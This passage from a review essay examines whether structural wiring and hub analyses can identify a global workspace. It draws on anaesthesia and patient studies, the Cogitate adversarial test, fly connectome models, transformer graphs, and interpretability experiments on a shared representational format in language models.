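These results complicate Shanahan's premise that physical connections are good evidence of how influence flows, because the wiring matched activity best when the animals were unconscious. One explanation is that signals travel further in the awake brain. If signals fade quickly, only directly connected regions become correlated, so activity resembles the wiring. If signals persist over several steps, regions with no direct connection can become correlated too. The signals still follow the axons, but direct connections are then a weaker predictor of which regions are correlated.

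Other experiments also separate wiring from activity. *Transient brain activity dynamics discriminate levels of consciousness during anesthesia* reports that the spatial layout of the macaque's functional networks survives anaesthesia, while their timing changes greatly and each network stays active for longer. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* describes experiments in which researchers stimulated the thalamus of macaques under propofol through implanted electrodes, trying to restore two features of wakefulness: a varied repertoire of activity patterns, and a widespread cortical response when a sequence of tones breaks an established rule. Because the wiring stays the same and the drug is still present, any recovery must come from a change in activity.

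### Human hubs when consciousness is lost

In *Loss of consciousness reduces the stability of brain hubs*, López-González, Panda and colleagues (2021) studied what happens to the hubs themselves. They scanned 16 healthy people before, during and after propofol sedation. They also compared 35 healthy people with 48 patients with brain injuries. Thirty-three of the patients were in a minimally conscious state, with fluctuating but reproducible signs of awareness, and the other 15 were awake but showed no such signs.

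They fitted a computer model to each person's scans. It treats the brain as 214 regions that can each oscillate and are linked by the average wiring of healthy people. The global coupling, *g*, multiplies the strength of every connection. Its best-fitting value fell from 2.0 before sedation to 0.9 during it, then rose to 1.4 in recovery. It was 1.7 in the healthy comparison group, 1.2 in the minimally conscious patients and 0.8 in the unresponsive ones. The same wiring could therefore reproduce each condition with a different value of *g*.

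A second number, *a*, describes how a region behaves. If it is negative, disturbances die out and the region is stable. If it is positive, the region keeps oscillating. Connections to the rest of the network also make a region more stable, so its effective value is

*a*ₑ = *a* − *gS*,

where *S* is the total strength of its connections. Suppose *a* is 0 everywhere, a hub has an *S* of 5 and an ordinary region has an *S* of 1. With *g* at 2.0, their effective values are −10 and −2, a difference of 8. With *g* at 0.9, they are −4.5 and −0.9, and the difference shrinks to 3.6. Weaker coupling thus makes hubs less distinctive although the wiring is unchanged.

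When López-González and colleagues let *a* vary between regions, hubs had strongly negative values in wakefulness and lost most of this extra stability in sedation and in the patients. They suggest that stable hubs anchor the awake brain while other regions vary, and they predict that hubs will respond less to local stimulation in conscious states than in unconscious ones. This prediction fits poorly with a workspace interpretation, in which hubs should respond strongly when content enters the workspace. But the scans were of people at rest, so they don't show how hubs respond to a stimulus.

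The argument from unchanged wiring applies only to the people given propofol. Injury had damaged the patients' wiring, and no region qualified as a hub by the standard set in healthy people. López-González and colleagues conclude that the patients had lost the rich club. Those who had lost it included the minimally conscious patients, who showed signs of awareness, so the finding does not show that consciousness needs a rich club. The loss was also incomplete, because the regions that are hubs in healthy people still had stronger links with each other than other regions did.

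Researchers also identify hubs from activity alone, and these functional hubs can move. *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels* cites evidence that they shift towards the front of the brain under propofol and become radically reorganised in coma. It also describes two patients with disorders of consciousness whose hubs shifted towards the back under propofol. The location of a functional hub is therefore not a reliable sign of consciousness in an individual patient.

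### Functional cores at rest and at work

If anatomy fixed the membership of the workspace, the same regions should form the core whatever a person is doing. In *Connective Core Structures in Cognitive Networks*, Baltazar, Guinle and colleagues (2019) tested this with 11 volunteers and 32 scalp electrodes. They recorded each person at rest, during a memory test, and during a test in which colour words may appear in a conflicting colour. They estimated the flow of information from one electrode to another by measuring how much the first signal's past improved prediction of the second. They defined hubs as electrodes with unusually high betweenness, and the connective core as the set of hubs.

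Between any two conditions, 39% to 42% of the hubs stayed in the core and kept the same role as a sender, a receiver or a balanced hub. According to the published breakdown, another 15% to 20% remained hubs but changed role. Roughly four in ten hubs therefore joined or left the core when the task changed, although the wiring stayed the same. Senders made up about two-thirds of the core at rest and nearly three-quarters in the memory test.

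These figures are only a rough guide to the brain's core. Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many areas, so it does not correspond to a single brain region, and 11 people are a small sample. Baltazar and colleagues also did not map their volunteers' wiring, so they could not check whether the stable part of the core coincided with the anatomical hubs.

Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021), in *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, applied a similar measure of directed information flow to brain scans of 1,003 healthy people. They looked for a functional rich club at rest and in each of seven tasks, and defined the workspace as the regions common to all eight. These regions bring together information from systems for perception, memory, evaluation and attention, which is close to Zacks and Jablonka's standard. When the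 researchers removed these regions from a whole-brain model, the effects supported a central role for them.

But the definition assumes that the workspace has a constant membership. It excludes regions that join only for one task, however widely they broadcast during it. The Baltazar results suggest that such regions may be a large part of the core at any moment. An anatomical core might then be the pool from which each task recruits a different set of hubs. That would fit Shanahan's shifting coalitions, but it would mean that no wiring map could show which regions are in the workspace at a given time.

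### Ignition and content in the prefrontal cortex

Researchers can learn little about individual conscious contents from resting scans. In 2025 the Cogitate consortium published a test that tracked the brain's responses to individual images. Supporters of the neuronal workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed on the predictions in advance with neutral researchers, who ran the experiments. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole, and its supporters expect to find this mainly at the back of the cortex.

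*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people. Of these, 120 had functional MRI scans and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. All of them saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

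The workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite briefly when an image appeared and again when it vanished, since a blank screen is new content. Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes analyzed, 123 responded when the image appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. A less restrictive search found one electrode with two responses, though they came earlier than predicted. The method could detect the pattern, as it did at ten electrodes in the visual cortex.

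The prefrontal cortex also carried only part of what people saw. A computer program could distinguish faces from objects about 70% of the time using electrodes there, compared with over 95% using electrodes at the back of the brain. From prefrontal activity, it could not identify which individual object a person had seen. It also could not identify which way a face was turned, except for a weak MEG result (35% correct, against 33% by chance) that may reflect signals leaking from other areas. The participants presumably experienced these details, so a prefrontal workspace that broadcasts every conscious content should have carried them.

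The third prediction was that the prefrontal cortex would briefly synchronise with areas specialised for faces or objects. Using the measure they had chosen in advance, the researchers found no such synchronisation at the predicted time. They did find it in the patients with electrodes when they used an exploratory measure based on changes in signal strength. The rival theory predicted sustained synchronisation at the back of the brain, which did not appear.

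The results bear mainly on where a workspace's anatomical core would be located. The experiment focused on the prefrontal cortex because the two theories disagree most about it, and did not test the parietal and cingulate hubs that appear in several human maps. Ferrante and colleagues note that a theorist could change the proposed anatomy and keep the idea of a workspace. Shanahan's graph-based definition makes this easy. A supporter could also argue that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts categories while the back of the brain supplies the details. But then the core would not carry all conscious content, and the theory would have to explain how details become conscious without being broadcast.

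The study may also have missed some activity. Each electrode averages over many neurons, and the study did not record single cells, so a sparse group of workspace neurons could have fired undetected. But the same electrodes recorded strong responses when the images appeared, which makes this a less convincing explanation for the missing response at the end. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record single cells more freely.

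### What a hub core adds to a model

In a simulation, researchers can remove the hubs and leave everything else alone. Zamora-López and colleagues did this with the wiring of the roundworm, cat, macaque and human. They treated each node as a source of random noise and calculated how strongly every pair of nodes would be correlated. They then scored how varied these correlations were:

*C* = 1 − (1/*C*ₘ) Σ |*p* − 1/*m*|.

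Here *m* is the number of equal bins for the correlations, *p* is the share of correlations in each bin, and *C*ₘ = 2(*m* − 1)/*m*. If every pair has the same correlation, as when all nodes are independent or all act in unison, *C* is 0. If the correlations are spread evenly over the bins, *C* is 1. A high score means that the nodes form groups that neither break up into independent nodes nor merge into one.

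All four connectomes scored higher than random networks that kept only their hubs or only their modules, so the score depends on the combination of the two. Cutting the links within the rich club lowered the score by 2.3% in the worm, 2.6% in the cat, 4.8% in the macaque and 1.5% in the human. In the first three, few or no random cuts of the same size lowered it as much. In the human network, 22% of random cuts lowered it more, so the effect was not significant.

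In these models, a hub core plays a modest role in producing varied activity, but there is no broadcast. The models also have no inhibition, firing thresholds or competition. Zamora-López and colleagues assumed that signals decay along longer paths, and they tested the rich club at the coupling value that gave each intact network its highest score.

In another model, the core's role fits a workspace less well. Gollo, Zalesky and colleagues (2015), in *Dwelling Quietly in the Rich Club*, placed identical groups of model neurons on the 242 regions of the collated macaque map. The groups produced fast bursts within a slower rhythm of about eight cycles a second, and regions whose slow peaks coincided formed temporary clusters. Rich-club regions stayed in their clusters longer than other regions did. Gollo and colleagues connect this stability with mood and the internal state of the body. A workspace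 core has to take up new content several times a second, so it would need to change quickly as well as be stable.

That result also depends on assumptions that do not come from the map. The standard simulation gives every connection the same weak strength and a delay of 15 milliseconds, whether it joins neighbouring areas or opposite ends of the cortex. The results held over a range of strengths and delays, but in a real brain, delays differ between connections.

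Some models include broadcast from the start. In Shanahan's *A spiking neuron model of cortical broadcast and competition* (2008), the workspace is a set of interconnected regions that can sustain and spread a pattern of activity while remaining open to new patterns from outside. Shanahan and Connor, in *Modeling the Neural Basis of Cognitive Integration and Consciousness*, argue that such a mechanism is likely to emerge in small-world brain networks. The models show that neurons can implement broadcast and competition. But because the modellers designed the workspace, its success is not evidence that a brain with a similar core uses that core in the same way.

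Ignition depends even more on what modellers add to the wiring. According to Mashour and colleagues, Dehaene and Changeux's simulations assume fast excitation up from the senses and slower excitation back down, through NMDA receptors. A later model by Joglekar and colleagues (2018) used macaque tracer data and was largely independent of the workspace theory. It produced late, sudden ignition only when local inhibition carefully balanced the excitation between areas and the signal was strong enough to reach the prefrontal cortex.

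A loop of two areas shows why this balance matters. If each area passes on 90% of the activity it receives, a signal falls to 81% of its strength after one round trip and to about 12% after ten. If each passes on 110%, the signal grows nearly sevenfold in ten round trips, unless inhibition or the neurons' maximum firing rate stops it first. Both loops have the same two connections, but a stimulus fades in the first and could ignite the second. The percentage passed on is called the gain, and an anaesthetic can change it without changing the wiring. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* applies this idea to a model of the whole human brain, linking the molecular effects of anaesthetics to how closely activity resembles the wiring.

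### Predicting activity from a connectome

Work on the fruit fly shows that a detailed connectome can sometimes predict what particular neurons do. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the whole adult brain, with more than 125,000 neurons. They took the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and its sign from the predicted transmitter. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar or water, the model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and others that the fly needs to start feeding. The model treated all neurons as electrically alike and silent until stimulated, so it could not represent the difference between wakefulness and sleep.

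Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion. They fixed the wiring and estimated the unknown properties of the neurons and strengths of single synapses by training the network to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Here too, the researchers had to know what the circuit is for as well as how it is wired.

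Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) found a general reason for this in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They built an artificial "teacher" network to stand for a brain, and a "student" network with the same connection strengths but without the teacher's values for individual neuron properties, such as gain. When they trained the student to produce the same output as the teacher, its internal activity was often quite different. Training the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons was enough to make the activity of its other neurons match as well.

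The result applies to recurrent networks, in which signals can return to where they started. Taste and motion detection depend largely on signals that move forward from the senses, and both have a known function. A workspace core is a harder case because ignition requires strong loops and the core's function is disputed. Researchers could train a model with a pigeon's or a fly's wiring to broadcast, much as Lappalainen and colleagues trained theirs to detect motion. Success would support the claim that the wiring can sustain broadcasting only if networks with scrambled wiring did worse after the same training. Researchers would still need to record from the animal's neurons to find out whether its brain broadcasts, though Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result suggests that a few well-chosen neurons might be enough.

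## The graphs of artificial neural networks

Researchers have all the information about an artificial neural network that a connectome leaves out. They know the exact strength and sign of every connection, can record every unit, and can rerun the same input after changing a single number. Even so, they can't necessarily identify a workspace from a wiring map alone, because they can draw the same network as several different graphs, and a hub in one may not exist in another.

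### Attention and the residual stream

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, calculates an update and adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass.

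Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. An attention head calculates a query for the current token and a key for every token so far, and takes the most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. The usual formula makes each token's share proportional to e raised to its score, so if the query scores 2 against one token and 0 against another, the head takes 88% from the first and 12% from the second. Different words in the same positions could swap the scores, so that the head takes more from the second token, without changing any weight.

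### Three graphs of one network

The coarsest graph has layers as its nodes. In a model with 48 layers, the residual stream lets each layer influence every later one, so the graph has 1,128 arcs (48 × 47/2). If the stream is also a node, each layer needs only one arc to the stream and one from it, or 96 in total. Shanahan attributes this kind of reduction to a connective core. The stream is a perfect hub in this graph because every path between layers runs through it.

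But the residual stream is a hub by design, so a transformer with random weights has the same hub. The hub also disappears if we leave the stream out and draw the 1,128 routes between layers as arcs. The tenth layer then has nine inputs and 38 outputs, and every layer has a total degree of 47. Betweenness is zero for all layers, because any two that can communicate have a direct arc. The graph with the stream also contains paths between all 2,256 ordered pairs of layers, but half of those paths are impossible in the transformer because they run from a later layer to an earlier one.

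In a finer graph, each node is a single unit. Every unit in a dense layer receives a connection from every unit in the previous layer, so all units in the layer have the same degree. The connection density between the two layers is 100%, compared with 97% in the mouse cortex. Because every possible connection is already present, a null model that swaps connections cannot change the graph. Hubs appear only if researchers discard the weaker weights.

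The choice of threshold is arbitrary, as it is for brains, and in many artificial networks the sizes of the weights are partly arbitrary too. These networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change what the network computes. Suppose a unit has 100 incoming weights of 0.05 and 100 outgoing weights of 0.5, and researchers keep only weights above 0.1. The unit seems to have 100 outputs and no inputs before the rescaling, and 100 inputs and no outputs after it. If the factor is four instead of ten, all 200 connections pass the threshold and the unit looks like a hub.

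The third kind of graph has features as its nodes. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something recognisable, such as a spider or the past tense. Researchers train a separate program to break the network's activity into features, then estimate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the output. The result is an attribution graph, which traces causes for one input, so different prompts produce different graphs. If the prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the graph may include a spider feature that leads to the answer "8".

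| Nodes | Edges | Hubs | Changes with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and the residual stream | Reading and writing | The stream, by design | no |
| Layers only | Routes to later layers | None by total degree | no |
| Units | Weights | Depend on the threshold | no |
| Active features | Estimated causal effects | Depend on the input | yes |

The attribution graph comes closest of these to recording broadcast, but a feature with many outgoing edges is a hub only for the prompt being traced. A workspace should carry different contents at different times, so researchers would have to compare attribution graphs from many prompts and look for a channel or format that the hub features share.

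### Loops within and between forward passes

Suppose the middle 16 of the 48 layers are a candidate core. All 16 earlier layers can send it signals and all 16 later layers can receive signals from it, so it has wide input and wide output. But no layer outside the core can both send it signals and receive signals from it. A process in layer 10, for example, can contribute to what the core contains but can't receive the result. Within the core, 120 of the 240 possible arcs exist, and none is matched by an arc in the opposite direction.

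Any other block of middle layers would give much the same result, so the graph provides no reason to choose these 16. A wiring test is most useful for ruling out direct influence where a connection is missing. The graph also weakens this use, because the only connections missing between a transformer's layers are the backward ones, which two-way links require.

When the model produces a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so a result from the last layers can reach the first. This route carries little information, because choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream contains thousands of numbers. Attention also lets later tokens use the internal results of earlier ones, but a layer can read only what the layers below it have produced.

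Some designs include loops. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times, so a late layer can influence an early one on the next pass. Mamba models give each layer a recurrent state that is updated at every token. This loop connects each layer only to its own past, so it adds memory but no two-way links between layers.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, tried to read intermediate concepts in four Mamba models from the residual stream, from the recurrent state, and from both. One such concept is Seattle, in a question that identifies a state by its Space Needle. Combining the two worked better than using the stream alone on at least five of six kinds of task in every model. On arithmetic with several operations, one model scored 0.80 with the state and 0.46 with the stream, where 1 is perfect. A map of the residual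 stream alone would therefore miss part of what these models hold. But when Wang and Reid replaced an intermediate concept, the models often just named the new concept instead of using it to work out a new answer.

A forward pass can also imitate a loop for a limited number of steps. If two brain areas exchange signals five times, they perform ten steps of processing, which a network could carry out in ten layers. Gurnee and colleagues argue that depth may therefore partly substitute for recurrence. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache accept that depth could mimic the workspace's dynamics. They still consider the lack of self-driven recurrent activity a key difference. A transformer does nothing between inputs, so it can't reproduce the spontaneous activity that distinguishes an awake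 brain from an anaesthetised one.

### A fully known machine

Shanahan's case for inferring function from wiring depended on a contrast with the internet, where software chooses the route of each message. Attention makes transformers partly like the internet in this respect. The weights fix the rule for matching queries with keys, but the text determines which tokens exchange information, so two inputs can produce very different patterns of information flow through the same wiring.

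A conventional processor goes further in this direction, because its program determines what its circuits are doing. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on one in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors and a completely known wiring diagram, and treated three video games as its behaviours.

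Jonas and Kording used a program designed for connectomes to sort the transistors into types by their connections and positions. Some types matched real roles, such as transistors driven by the chip's clock, but the analysis did not reveal how the chip processes information. They also disabled the transistors one at a time. About 45% of these lesions had no effect, a similar share stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. The transistors in this last group perform basic operations, such as addition, that the other games happened not to use in the same way, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the lesions that some are specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

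The program looked for types of transistor, not hubs, so the study does not directly test rich-club analysis. But the chip illustrates the same dependence on the choice of nodes. It has internal buses, shared wires that normally carry one value at a time from one component to any others that need it. A bus would be a small hub with wide input and output if the nodes were components and buses, but only a set of connections if the nodes were transistors. The bus has limited capacity and many components can read it, yet few people would call the chip conscious.

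The analogy is limited because engineers designed the chip to run any program, while evolution and learning fit a brain's wiring to particular tasks. A trained transformer is more like a brain in this respect, because training sets its weights. Researchers should therefore be able to learn more about a transformer's function from its weights than about a processor's function from its wires, provided that they look at the right nodes.

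### Claims about language models and agents

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a checklist of indicators in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), drawn from several theories of consciousness. Their four workspace conditions, as Butlin, Long and two other researchers restate them in the same external commentary, are:

- specialised modules that work in parallel;
- a workspace with limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck;
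- broadcast of its content to all modules;
- selection of new content that depends on what the workspace already contains.

The residual stream as a whole fits these conditions poorly. It carries nearly everything the model represents, so it is not much of a bottleneck, and early layers never receive what later layers write. It's also unclear what would count as the modules.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini find a better candidate in language agents, programs that connect a language model to separate systems for functions such as memory and planning. In *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), they argue that if global workspace theory is correct, such agents might easily be made conscious, if they are not conscious already. An agent can return results to these systems, so it has loops that a forward pass lacks.

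Other researchers build a workspace into their systems. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) describes a group of language-model agents with a workspace that broadcasts its content to all of them at once. More commonly, agents share a store of information called a blackboard, and each has to check it for changes. A simple graph could look the same for both designs, with two-way links between each agent and a central store, because it doesn't show whether agents check the store or are sent its content.

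Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed a "global latent workspace" in 2021. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (Kanai, 2026) describes it as relying on two-way translation between specialised systems and a shared format. For example, a vision network and a language network represent a dog differently, so a connection between them is of little use unless the receiving network can interpret the signal. Degree and betweenness do not measure whether it can.

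### A shared format inside Claude

Gurnee and colleagues looked for a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, though nobody had designed the models to have one. For each token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the residual stream that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and about 25 directions are typically active at once. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words are present in the J-space at any time.

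To test for broadcast, the researchers replaced one concept with another and asked different questions about it. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the capital, language and continent that the model names. The model gave the answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the exchange. It did so in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. The J-space therefore makes some concepts available for many uses, but the evidence is not equally strong for all concepts.

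Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a hub in the weights. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplified the output directions of single units no more than random ones. They then ranked the attention heads by how strongly and faithfully their weights copy J-space content, and disabled the top 1%. At the most affected layers, 67% of the leading J-space tokens remained, compared with 86% after disabling the same number of random heads. The rate at which the model could report a concept the researchers had planted in its activity fell from 54% to 9%.

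These results show that a network's weights can contain evidence of broadcast that does not appear in a graph of its units. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the J-space has no dedicated units, because the units that carry it also carry other content. The original neuronal theory assigns the workspace to particular cells.

In the external commentary, Butlin, Long and their co-authors accept that some of Claude's representations are especially accessible, but want more evidence that these form one workspace. The method selects directions for their effect on the output, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the model too. The averages for the attention heads could also hide heads that each copy only part of the J-space. Without clear modules, it is unclear what a global broadcast would have to reach. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified how a concept enters the J-space.

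The entry does resemble ignition in being all-or-nothing. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers, activity changed smoothly with the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. However, a forward pass has no loop to sustain this activity.

Neel Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the study on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and report in the external commentary that they reproduced the core claims. But the bands of layers were less distinct, and the tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because the model was weaker or the experimenters made errors. On questions requiring two steps of recall, replacing the final answer always worked better than replacing the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy to separate the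 two.

### From connections to use

Kanai gives a general reason why hub measures can fail. A group may contain some nodes that receive widely and others that send widely, but have no route between them. This is the problem with combining the fly's integrators and broadcasters into one workspace. Kanai's measure follows signals that enter a candidate group, pass through it and leave:

*C* *A*ᵏ *B*.

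Here *B* holds the effects of the rest of the network on the group, *A* the effects within the group, and *C* the group's effects on the rest, while *k* is the number of steps inside the group. Suppose one node in the group receives signals from the rest of the network with a strength of 0.5, and another sends signals to the rest with a strength of 0.5. If no arc runs from the first node to the second, the result is zero for every *k*. If an arc with a strength of 0.4 runs from the first to the second, the result for *k* = 1 is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

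Kanai uses these products to calculate how much the group could transmit, how well its inputs and outputs match, how many independent signals it can carry, and how many pairs of specialists it connects. In an artificial network of 64 nodes, these four scores distinguished a planted workspace from dense hubs, from groups that only sent or only received, and from a group whose senders and receivers had no common route.

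A forward pass lacks most of the routes that the last score counts. Suppose a group of middle layers is the candidate, and the early and late layers are the two specialists. Of the four possible routes (early to early, early to late, late to early and late to late), only early to late exists, so the group scores 0.25 out of 1. Kanai also warns against using a wiring map for *A*, because the measure depends on the effects that nodes actually have on each other.

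Even a working route does not show how the receiver uses a message. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a small language model to test this. One module has the facts about who holds each object, another has the facts about where each person is, and they can communicate only through a workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module could send the holder's name and the second could look up that person's location, which is how a workspace should combine the knowledge of specialists. But if a module has access to both kinds of fact, it could find the location itself and send it to the other to repeat. The answer would be right in both cases, and cutting the connection would disrupt both.

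He and Wu therefore moved a message from one story into another. In the first story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. In the second, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The second module should output "room" if it does not use the message, "kitchen" if it repeats a finished answer from the message, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in its own memory.

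With the transplanted message, four trained versions of the model gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. When He and Wu kept the message but restored the second module's original memory search, the original output returned in all but one case, so the message worked by changing what the module looked up.

When the modules had a second route between them, switching off the workspace had little effect, but the transplant still showed that the model was using it. The method also worked at a known communication channel in an existing transformer, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. These tests involve simple facts and a known channel, so they do not show that large language models generally combine information through a workspace.

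He and Wu also compared two models that differed only in their training data. One repeated finished answers, and the other combined the message with its own knowledge. Both models gave the same results when He and Wu measured accuracy, switched off the channel, or performed an ordinary transplant, in which repeating and combining predict the same answer. A diagram of modules and connections would also be identical for both.
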